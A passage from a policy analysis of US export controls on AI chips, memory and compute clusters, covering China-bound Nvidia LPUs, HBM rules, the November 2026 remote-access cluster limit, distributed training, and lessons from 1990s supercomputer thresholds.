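In March 2026, Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing a version of its Groq chips for China. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts* (2026), one of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had neither downgraded the chips nor designed them specially for China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the story "totally false", according to an update to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version* (2026).

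On 20 August, a second report, from The Information, cited two Nvidia employees as saying that the company planned to ship small batches of the LPU by the end of the year and that several Chinese customers had already placed orders. Nvidia had reportedly rewritten its software so that the LPU could work with processors available in China, where the company can't sell its latest GPUs. Nvidia denied this report too. A spokesperson quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* said that Nvidia had no LPU sales in China "today" and no "China-specific" LPU in its plans.

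Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* notes that this denial is narrower than Huang's. The denial does not rule out later sales of the standard LPU, and The Information had said that the chip was unchanged because it already complied with US rules. By the calculation above, the LPU can comply only in the sense that it is eligible for a licence.

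No later report confirms any sales, and Nvidia's other business in China has since shrunk. In November 2026, the company said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips there, although it had licences and had sold $2.4 billion worth the previous quarter. Interim chief executive Colette Kress gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. Beijing may also object to LPUs, as it did to the H20 when it blocked purchases in 2025.

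If LPUs did reach China, they could be more useful there than their TPP suggests, because they supply the bandwidth that Huawei's 950PR lacks, while the 950PR supplies the arithmetic that they lack. Working well together would depend on software and a fast link between the two chips, and nobody has publicly tested the pairing.

### Controls on memory

Since December 2024, the United States has also restricted exports of HBM to China as a separate component. It can do this because factories make HBM stacks separately and attach them to the processor later. The aim is to slow Chinese production of AI chips, which limits on finished American chips can't do.

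The rule requires a licence for a memory stack if its memory bandwidth density, which is its bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres, is above 2. Adiletta and colleagues give a bandwidth of 1,280 gigabytes per second for a current HBM3e stack, so the stack would need an area of more than 640 square millimetres to stay below the limit. That is most of the area of an H100's processor die, and real stacks are far smaller. Ordinary DRAM has much less bandwidth for its area and is not covered.

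This measure is closer than TPP to what decode needs, and there is some evidence that the control has had an effect. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, the 950PR's slow memory is part of that evidence. However, an AI Frontiers commentary that argues for tighter controls describes several gaps.

The largest was advance warning. American officials had signalled the rule for nine months, and Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung in that time. Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. Those 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's earlier Ascend 910C chips, which use eight each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026, and much of the Samsung memory is an older type that doesn't suit the 950DT.

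The rule also does not cover HBM already attached to an AI chip. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove and reuse the memory. SemiAnalysis believes this trade has stopped, judging by the companies' revenues. Buyers can also get HBM legally in a finished product such as a licensed H200, which contains 141 gigabytes of it, and they don't need to remove it. That memory is faster than anything Chinese chip makers offer.

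China can also make its own HBM, and the controls on manufacturing equipment are incomplete. Companies in Japan and the Netherlands are exempt from the broadest equipment rules and can still sell some older lithography machines. The controls also leave out tools for hybrid bonding, a way of joining memory layers that will probably be important for future HBM. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, is not on the trade blacklist that would cut it off from American suppliers, partly because of Japanese lobbying. One analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that CXMT probably has enough equipment to produce HBM until 2026 or 2027.

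### Decode with ordinary memory

A decode chip can use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM or SRAM. In *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, Yuan and Long (2026) argue for chips with little arithmetic capacity and a lot of this cheap memory. Their example is the HTX-301, a card announced by the Taiwanese company Skymizer. The larger version has eight chips, 512 gigabytes of DDR5 (the memory in ordinary computers) and a total bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second. Its processors use 28-nanometre technology, many generations behind an H100's.

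The card is far below every American limit. It does about 29 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 470, and the lowest threshold is 1,600. But it can hold DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits per parameter, which takes about 400 gigabytes. A single H100 can't. Yuan and Long put the cheapest suitable Nvidia system, a server with eight H100s, at $350,000.

| System | Price | Users | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
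|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip HTX-301 card | $19,000 | 1 | 16 | $20 |
| Server with four smaller HTX-301 cards | $28,000 | 2 | 20.3 | $12 |
| Server with eight H100s | $350,000 | 16 | 17 | $21 |

Yuan works for ByteFuture, and Skymizer's chief executive and a product manager helped with the cards' configurations, parts prices and capabilities, according to the paper's acknowledgements. Much of the case for the HTX-301 therefore rests on information from its maker. The speeds are ratings, not independent measurements, but they are plausible. DeepSeek-R1 reads about 18.5 gigabytes of parameters per token at 4 bits, so 16 tokens per second would use only 36 per cent of the card's bandwidth.

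The figures for the H100 server are harder to accept. They come from a GitHub benchmark in which the whole server produced about 270 tokens per second for 16 users. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on H20s, which can do much less arithmetic per second than H100s. At 32 requests per chip, each user got 21 tokens per second, slightly more than on the HTX-301. A well-tuned H100 server with enough users would probably be much cheaper per token than the table suggests.

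Yuan and Long accept that their design can't compete at large scale. They estimate that a cluster of 96 H100s costs $0.26 per million tokens, while the HTX-301's best figure is about 46 times that. The card is also slow at prefill. At peak speed, it would take about 10 seconds to process a 4,000-token prompt for DeepSeek-R1 and more than five minutes for a 128,000-token prompt. Yuan and Long therefore suggest pairing the cards with a GPU.

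Cheap decode cards therefore do little to weaken controls meant to limit how much AI a country can run. A company with millions of users would pay far more per answer with these cards and still need faster chips to process the prompts. The cards matter more if the concern is a small group that wants a few answers from a strong open model. One card could generate a 10,000-token chain of reasoning in about ten minutes. The limits on TPP, DRAM bandwidth and HBM would not stop such a group from buying one, and limits low enough to do so would also cover ordinary gaming cards.

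## Do limits on clusters hold when AI work can be spread out?

A limit on individual chips doesn't restrict how many a buyer can combine. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that training one of the most advanced AI systems typically uses more than 100,000 H100s. Some rules therefore add up the computing power of all the chips in a data centre, or in several connected ones.

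This approach relies on the way developers have usually trained large models. The chips divide each batch of text between them, and each computes how the parameters should change to fit its share. They must combine these changes before any of them can start the next batch. This happens every few seconds, so slow links leave expensive chips idle, and developers put the chips close together. Cluster thresholds are based on the assumption that important AI work needs many closely connected chips in one place. If so, regulators only have to watch a fairly small number of very large buildings.

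### Earlier ways of counting

The oldest American example of a limit on clusters comes from scientific computing. In October 2022, BIS defined a "supercomputer" as a system that can do 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres).

The supercomputer definition is based on speed with 64-bit and 32-bit numbers, which AI work hardly uses, and it missed DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s. The same number of H100s would have counted as a supercomputer, reaching about 137 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits. Each H800's 64-bit speed was reduced to about 1 trillion operations per second, so DeepSeek's cluster reached only about 2 quadrillion. At 32 bits it reached about 137 quadrillion, which was below the higher 32-bit limit. With the shorter numbers used in AI, the two clusters would have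 had the same peak speed.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dropped the high-precision test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the order's reporting threshold for large clusters as 10^20 operations per second and a network speed of 100 gigabits per second. The order applied to machines in a single data centre. It didn't specify the length of the numbers used in those operations, so a cluster could reach the computing threshold with about 101,000 H200s at 16 bits or half as many at 8 bits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

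In its last days, the Biden administration also published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have counted chips by country, whether or not they were connected. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a national quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### The rule of November 2026

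The current cluster limit took effect on 19 November 2026 and narrows a gap in BIS's export rules. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that these rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in another country.

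The rule's limit of 12 million TPP applies to computing power for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide these companies with more than that, and officials consider each application case by case.

The requirement also applies after the first sale. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts providing that much computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they risk future export restrictions. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

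An operator can't avoid the limit just by dividing a service between buildings, because the rule adds up the TPP of "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that work as a unified whole over a network, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. It expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

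The limit does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these "do not pose the same national security threat". It worries about models that could help an adversary develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks, steal algorithms or spread disinformation. It calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones, because exporters already need a licence to send the chips themselves to these companies.

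The legal text uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", for what almost everyone else calls AI. A recent executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, introduced the term, which doesn't limit the rule to systems smarter than people. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

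A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

The market reacted within days. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 had fallen and that Asian data centres were seeking American customers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. The country restrictions may explain much of this, so it is too early to attribute it to the cluster limit. According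 to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### What 12 million TPP buys

The new limit is very low by the standards of frontier training. It corresponds to about 758 H200s, less than one per cent of the chips in a typical frontier cluster. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32.4 million, 2.7 times the limit. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H200s could do the training calculations for GPT-3 in about 12 days and those for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in eight months.

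In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth for single chips, but the cluster limit counts only TPP. Clusters with the same total TPP can therefore have very different amounts of memory bandwidth, depending on the chips they use.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips for 12 million TPP | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 222 | 1,780 |
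| Nvidia H100 | about 15,830 | 758 | 2,540 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 574 | 3,440 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 3,640 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 5,068 | 20,300 |

At the limit, a cluster of B300s has about half the memory bandwidth of a cluster of H200s. Generating text depends mainly on bandwidth, so the limit is stricter for the newer chip when it is used this way. If chipmakers keep increasing arithmetic speed faster than memory speed, the limit will become stricter still for this use, without any decision by BIS.

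The H20 is at the other extreme. In the earlier example of eight-chip servers with 256 users each, enough H100s to reach 12 million TPP would produce about 1.4 million tokens per second. H20s with the same total TPP would produce 4 million. But the H20 probably doesn't count towards the limit. Morrison Foerster list the export classifications that the rule covers, and the H20's specifications are just below the published thresholds for them. The cluster limit therefore leaves out chips that fall below the chip thresholds. BIS could deal with the H20 separately, as it did for sales to China in 2025.

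Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU shows that bandwidth alone would also be a poor measure. About 1,250 of these chips reach the limit, and their on-chip memory has a combined bandwidth of 187,500 terabytes per second. But together they can store only 625 gigabytes, too little for DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits per parameter.

### Work that tolerates distance

Serving users is the easiest kind of AI work to spread out. A question and its answer are usually a few kilobytes of text. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which slightly delays the start of the answer but doesn't slow the words that follow. Fast links matter only between the chips that share one copy of the model, and one copy of DeepSeek-R1 can run on a single server with eight H20s. A company with millions of users can run many copies in different countries, and the copies don't need to communicate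 with each other.

Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is almost as easy to spread out. A million tokens of attempts take up only a few megabytes. Sending new copies of the model to the chips takes more data, but the chips can keep generating attempts with an older version until the new one arrives.

In 2025, the start-up Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, over the public internet. Contributors around the world generated attempts at problems on their own hardware, while a central group of chips updated the model. As developers devote more of their compute to reinforcement learning, more of a model's training can take place far from the main cluster.

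Pre-training is much harder to spread across sites because the chips exchange so much data. Some large developers have solved this by building very fast networks between sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Both runs needed private connections that few organisations can afford.

### Training that communicates rarely

Another approach is to reduce how much the chips need to communicate. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. DiLoCo splits the chips into groups, each with a complete copy of the model. Each group trains its copy separately for hundreds of steps on its own share of the text. The groups then average their changes to the parameters, and all continue from the combined version. In tests with eight groups, DiLoCo matched conventional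 training while communicating 500 times less. Those models were tiny, however, with at most 400 million parameters.

Data centres can train a larger model together with little delay if they exchange updates infrequently. Suppose two sites, each with 2,000 H200s, train a 70-billion-parameter model over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If each site processes about 2 million tokens per step at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a step takes 1.1 seconds. The changes to the parameters occupy 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, so exchanging them takes 11.2 seconds. Exchanging them after every step would make training take about 11 times as long, while exchanging them every 500 steps would add 2 per cent to the training time.

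Averaging so rarely could produce a worse model, since the copies drift apart between exchanges. Google researchers tested this in 2025 on models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that the loss of quality shrank as models grew. Another version of DiLoCo sends different parts of the model at different times, in 4-bit numbers, while the chips continue to calculate, which removes most of the remaining waiting time. But every group still has to hold the whole model and its training data structures. For a model with 70 billion parameters, these take up about a terabyte, nearly all the memory of a server with eight H200 chips.

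Public training runs over the internet have grown quickly from a very small base. The FLOP figures below use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Pre-training run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, over the internet | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B, over the internet | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
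| Llama 3 70B, centralised | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

In March 2026, Covenant-72B's developers described it as the largest collaborative pre-training run of its kind. They reported results competitive with centrally trained models that had used similar or larger amounts of compute. But the run used less than a tenth of the compute used for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and about a two-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4's post-training alone.

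Training over long distances seems moderately less efficient. Prime Intellect reported that the chips training INTELLECT-1 were calculating 83 per cent of the time when they were spread over three continents, compared with 96 per cent when they were all in the United States. The intercontinental setup therefore needed about 20 per cent more chip time than a cluster with no idle time. The full loss of efficiency compared with centralised training is probably greater, because this figure leaves out breakdowns, the work of coordinating many owners and any loss of quality.

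### What a wider network means for the limit

A limit on single buildings, like the one in the 2023 executive order, was already out of date for developers such as Google. BIS's definition of linked data centres is better suited to spread-out work because it depends on how the sites operate together and sets no minimum connection speed. Two sites that constantly shift customers between them are clearly linked. It is less clear whether the definition covers two sites that train separate copies of a model and average them every few minutes. BIS has a reasonable case for counting them because they are producing one model together, but the words "as a unified whole" could be read to exclude them.

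It is harder to tell whether the sites are working together. A cloud company can see the chips its customers rent from it, but not those they rent elsewhere. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among several providers or countries. He also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for each provider to track each customer's total chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. This would catch slow, steady use better than a limit on speed, but someone would still have to combine the records of different providers.

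Low-communication training is therefore a weaker threat to cluster limits than its publicity suggests, at least at the frontier. The largest public runs that use it are still small, and training a leading model across several data centres would still take a huge number of restricted chips. Inference and reinforcement learning are more of a problem now, because they can already run on scattered groups of chips with little overhead, and BIS says it wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training.

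### Chips that work only in small groups

Some researchers and officials have considered a physical alternative, building chips that can exchange data quickly only within a small, fixed group. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of hardware and policy specialists, suggest encrypting the links between chips. This could let an inspector confirm which chips belong to a cluster and could limit how many can connect.

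In the sealed group that BIS suggested in 2023, up to 256 chips would share an outside connection of 1 gigabyte per second. A buyer could use the chips for most ordinary purposes. With 256 H200s, the group would have 36 terabytes of memory, enough for dozens of copies of DeepSeek-R1. It would take about three years to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed.

DiLoCo makes the speed limit on outside connections much less effective. For the 70-billion-parameter model, with the same number of tokens per step as before, a sealed group of 256 H200s would take about 73 minutes to complete 500 steps. Exchanging 140 gigabytes at 1 gigabyte per second would then take a little over two minutes. The limit would therefore slow DiLoCo training by only about 3 per cent, compared with a factor of 17 for conventional training.

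A lower cap would work better, but it would start to interfere with legitimate work. If the same group served the 70-billion-parameter model to users, it would generate roughly 620,000 tokens, or 2.5 megabytes of text, per second. Low-communication training would need an average of 32 megabytes per second, or 8 if the groups sent 4-bit numbers. A cap between 2.5 and 8 megabytes per second could in theory allow the group to serve text while obstructing training. But even at 8 megabytes per second, loading DeepSeek-R1 onto the chips would take almost a day, and the group could hardly serve images or video. Researchers could also close the gap between 2.5 and 8 megabytes per second by finding training methods that communicate even less.

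The maximum group size is also hard to set. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 recommends 320 GPUs as the basic unit for generating text, because the model spreads its experts across that many chips. A 256-chip group would be too small for that layout, although V3 can run on fewer chips less efficiently. A limit chosen to allow inference would have to rise as inference systems grow, and each increase would also allow larger training runs.

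These mechanisms would also have to survive physical attack. O'Gara and colleagues list tampering by well-resourced states as an open problem, along with the variety of ways developers connect their chips. Sealed groups can't guarantee that the chips inside will only do inference, but they might still be useful as one restriction among several, since they would make large-scale training harder and force anyone attempting it to rely on newer methods.

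### Telling training from inference

If regulators could see what chips were doing, they could control training without restricting inference, and check whether a data centre that claims the recommender exemption runs recommenders. Cloud companies already record much of the information this would require. Training a large model has traditionally involved steady power use, busy arithmetic units and regular bursts of traffic between chips, while the load on an inference service rises and falls with customer demand during the day.

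Programs can recognise such patterns when operators aren't trying to hide them. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use. But the task was to distinguish AI training from other computing in general, which is easier than distinguishing it from AI inference. Nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against operators trying to disguise their work, and they were less accurate when training was divided among providers.

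Even a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate would raise many false alarms in a large cloud. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs that a regulator wants to find, and the classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time for both kinds of job. It would find 95 of the runs but also flag 495 harmless jobs, so more than four-fifths of its alarms would be false. That could still be acceptable for choosing which customers to question, but it would be a poor basis for shutting chips down automatically.

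Changes in AI methods are also erasing the differences between training and inference that a classifier would look for. Reading long prompts keeps arithmetic units busy, much as pre-training does. Mixture-of-experts models create heavy traffic between chips even during inference. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning on H100s, the chips spent more than half their time generating attempts, which is ordinary inference. If a developer gives that job to separate chips, those chips perform only inference.

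In principle, model updates could still distinguish chips that generate attempts for training, which receive a new version of the model every few minutes or hours, from a commercial service, which might change its model every few weeks. But a regulator would need to recognise those updates within encrypted traffic and follow the attempts to wherever the training takes place. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, which could help. Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can reach them through the chip's firmware.

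## What happens to thresholds when the kind of computer changes?

Today's chip and cluster limits are based on the assumption that advanced AI runs on large numbers of digital chips that multiply low-precision numbers. If AI moved to a different kind of computer, the limits might measure the wrong thing. American export officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when clusters of ordinary processors began to do the work of supercomputers.

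### Counting operations, 1991 to 2006

From 1991, the United States used a score called composite theoretical performance (CTP) to decide which computers needed an export licence. CTP was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials wanted to keep powerful machines away from foreign programmes that designed nuclear weapons, missiles, submarines and military aircraft.

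*Category 4*, a 2001 copy of the computer section of the control list, gives the calculation in three steps. The exporter first worked out how many additions or multiplications each arithmetic unit could do per second. It then multiplied this rate by a factor for the length of the numbers, equal to 1/3 + bits/96, which is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. Finally, it added up the results, counting the fastest unit in full and any others sharing its memory at 75 per cent. Units with separate memories could count for much less, depending on their number and the speed of their links.

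If a computer has four processors that share a memory, and each does a billion 64-bit operations per second, one processor scores 1,000 MTOPS and the whole computer scores 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250. If the processors can also do 32-bit operations twice as fast, each scores 2,000 × 2/3 = 1,333 instead, because the higher figure counts. The total score rises by a third, although the computer is no better at the 64-bit work that weapons designers needed. TPP would give the same score in both cases.

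Ordinary processors soon caught up with the limits. Until February 1994, a machine that scored 195 MTOPS counted as a "supercomputer", according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). By the autumn of 2000, the industry expected to sell a single mass-market processor that scored 6,100. The limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia rose from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 28,000 in August 2000. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the president announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002. The new limit was 27 times the 1996 limit.

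The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected to how officials chose these numbers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that the limit of 28,000 MTOPS was just above the score of an eight-processor computer that manufacturers expected to sell widely in early 2001, so officials were basing the limit on the market. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report to Congress discussed only 22.

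### How clusters undermined the limit

A buyer could also get past the limit by linking several ordinary computers. In 2000, the best clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. GAO showed a picture of a cluster at a research centre in India, a restricted country. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost, and the necessary software was widely available.

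These clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines, and running them took a lot of skilled labour. Some military problems could not be split into parts. Even so, GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective, and that MTOPS was an outdated measure because it ignored the speed of memory and of the connections between processors.

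Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University had expected this in a 1995 study for the same two departments. They looked for a gap between the fastest computers that governments could no longer keep from a determined buyer and the slowest ones that could do important military work. An export limit is useful only inside that gap. They found that clusters were raising the lower end of the gap and would inevitably make controls less effective.

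The upper edge was harder to find. According to GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls*, the 1995 study was a key element in the government's decision to loosen the controls. But the study's principal author told GAO's auditors that nobody had assessed what particular countries could do with the computers. Goodman and Wolcott tried again in 1998 with Patrick Homer, and reported that American intelligence agencies had given them few answers.

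### Weighted teraflops

In April 2006, the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which is still in use for whole computers. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the formula is short:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Vector supercomputers came closer to their peak speed on real scientific problems than other machines did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) calls the 0.3 a rough approximation, based on how the two kinds of machine compared across a range of applications.

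Three examples based on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) show the effect. The limit at the time was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT).

| System | Processors | Peak speed (trillion 64-bit operations/s) | Weight | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC SX-8, a vector supercomputer | 512 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| Cray XT3, with AMD processors and a special network | 4,096 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
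| AMD processors of the same speed in 1,024 ordinary servers | 4,096 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

The weights corrected the ranking of the first two machines. The NEC has less than 40 per cent of the Cray's peak speed but scores higher, which matches its better performance on real work. Counting only 64-bit operations also stopped operations on shorter numbers from inflating the scores.

The third row shows a gap in the new score, which does not add together computers linked by a standard network such as Ethernet. A cluster of them has the score of its fastest single server, however many it contains. Officials knew of this gap and chose 0.75 WT partly because China already had clusters of that power built from ordinary parts, and they preferred to concentrate on special machines they could still control.

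APP also turned out to be useless for AI, which came to depend on the shorter number formats that officials had just removed from the score. A processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero. If both chips are counted as non-vector processors, an H100 scores about 20 WT and an H800, which has reduced 64-bit speed, scores about 0.3, even though the two are equally fast at 16-bit arithmetic.

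### What the precedent means for AI chips

MTOPS limits failed mainly because buyers could build a substitute for a restricted computer from parts sold everywhere. Factories made tens of thousands of ordinary PC processors a month. AI clusters also combine many chips, but the useful chips are themselves restricted. A buyer limited to chips with a TPP just below 1,600 would need ten of them to match the peak speed of one H200. Replacing a cluster of 100,000 H200s would take about a million of these chips, all linked together. That penalty is much larger than the 10 to 30 per cent penalty for clustering in 2000.

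The military uses of the 1990s also differed from frontier AI in how their computing needs changed over time. A given weapons simulation needs a roughly fixed amount of computation, so a limit loses its value once ordinary computers can do that much. The developers of the best AI models have kept using more, so a limit can still hold a rival back even when it no longer stops them from building last year's models. A specific dangerous ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, is more like the weapons simulation, and the computation needed to reproduce it tends to fall every year once some model has it.

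The precedent applies most directly to the score itself. Officials used CTP for fifteen years before deciding that it no longer ranked computers correctly. Their reasons included number length and memory, which also cause problems for TPP. In 2000, a Pentagon official told GAO about an idea to control computers by the bandwidth between processor and memory, 25 years before BIS set such a limit for AI chips. According to the 2006 rule, officials did not adopt the idea at the time because measures that included memory or interconnect bandwidth were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

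APP limits have also had to be updated often. The main limit rose from 0.75 WT in 2006 to 70 WT in 2023. Later that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) noted that companies would soon be able to build computers above another set of APP levels "without any additional technology".

### Different hardware, same amount of work

Advanced AI could still need an enormous number of calculations but no longer do them on digital chips. Engineers are working on several alternatives. Analog chips represent numbers as physical quantities, such as voltage, instead of binary digits. In one common design, in-memory computing, each memory cell stores a parameter as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. Because the parameters stay in place, most of the memory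 traffic that slows down decode disappears. Optical chips can do similar sums with light. Neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chips pass short pulses between artificial neurons and do work only when a pulse arrives.

BIS's October 2022 rule accounted for analog chips by treating each analog operation as if it used 8-bit numbers, so an analog chip reached the processing limit of 4,800 at 600 trillion operations per second. *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) gives a much looser limit of 38,400 trillion operations per second. It appears to multiply the limit by 8, whereas the rule multiplies the chip's speed by 8.

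The definition of TPP that BIS introduced a year later doesn't mention analog operations. It probably still covers most analog and optical AI chips, because it counts the multiply-accumulate steps these chips perform, and the rule's examples include in-memory and neural processors. But the exporter now has to use the actual bit length of the inputs, and a voltage has no bit length. The natural solution is to use the bit length of the digital numbers that the chip converts into voltages. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit inputs would then have a TPP of 4,000, below the main limit of 4,800. Under the 2022 method, it would have scored 8,000.

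Performance density might not catch such a chip either. Designers can build many analog and optical chips with older, planar transistors, whose dies don't count towards the area. The area would then be zero, so performance density couldn't be calculated.

Brain-inspired chips fit the definition of TPP least well. When a pulse arrives, the receiving neuron adds a stored number to its total without multiplying anything. Under a literal reading of the definition, these chips would have a TPP of zero, much as a processor without 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero. BIS could instead treat each addition as a multiplication by one, but exporters would need guidance saying so.

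A much older rule, entry 4A004 of the 2001 list, instead controls "neural computers" and "optical computers" by name, with no minimum speed. The entry is still on the control list, according to the third-party listing *Classification Details*. Naming a technology avoids having to measure it, but covers weak and strong machines alike. The meaning of a name can also change over time. Makers of ordinary phones now advertise "neural" processors, which nobody treats as neural computers in the 2001 sense.

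These gaps matter only if the alternatives become competitive. In *Wafer Wars*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) predicted that American controls would lead China to invest heavily in in-memory, brain-inspired or other analog chips. They thought none of these chips looked promising for the models of the time, but pointed out that AI researchers favour methods that suit existing chips, so different hardware might lead to different methods. Their forecasts deserve some caution, because they also said that Nvidia could not design another worthwhile chip for China under the new rules, and Nvidia announced the H20 the following month.

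BIS could fix most of these definitions fairly easily, because advanced AI would still need a lot of specialised hardware that somebody would have to make and sell. Losing control over supply is a bigger worry. The United States can restrict leading AI chips partly because very few factories can make them. If a new design worked well with older manufacturing technology, China could produce it at home, and even a well-defined American export limit would have little effect.

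### AI that needs far less computation

A method that needs little computation would be a much more serious problem for chip thresholds. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks such a method is likely to exist. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a child learns to speak from perhaps a hundred million words, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Byrnes infers that the brain learns much more efficiently than today's language models, and that researchers could eventually discover its method and write it as software. In a January 2023 essay, he gave about a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC of the time, with an RTX 4090 graphics card, could run human-level AI at human speed.

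Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second and considers 10^15 more likely than not to be enough. At 16 bits, these figures convert to TPP as follows:

| Computation needed (FLOP/s) | TPP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 160 | A tenth of the lowest US limit |
| 10^14 | 1,600 | The lowest US limit for data-centre chips |
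| 10^15 | 16,000 | About one H200 |
| 10^17 | 1.6 million | About 100 H200s |

Training would take more computation, but not much by current standards. Thirty years of experience at 10^14 FLOP per second adds up to about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the European threshold. A cluster of H200s at the November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could do this computation in under four days, if the developer could supply the experience that fast.

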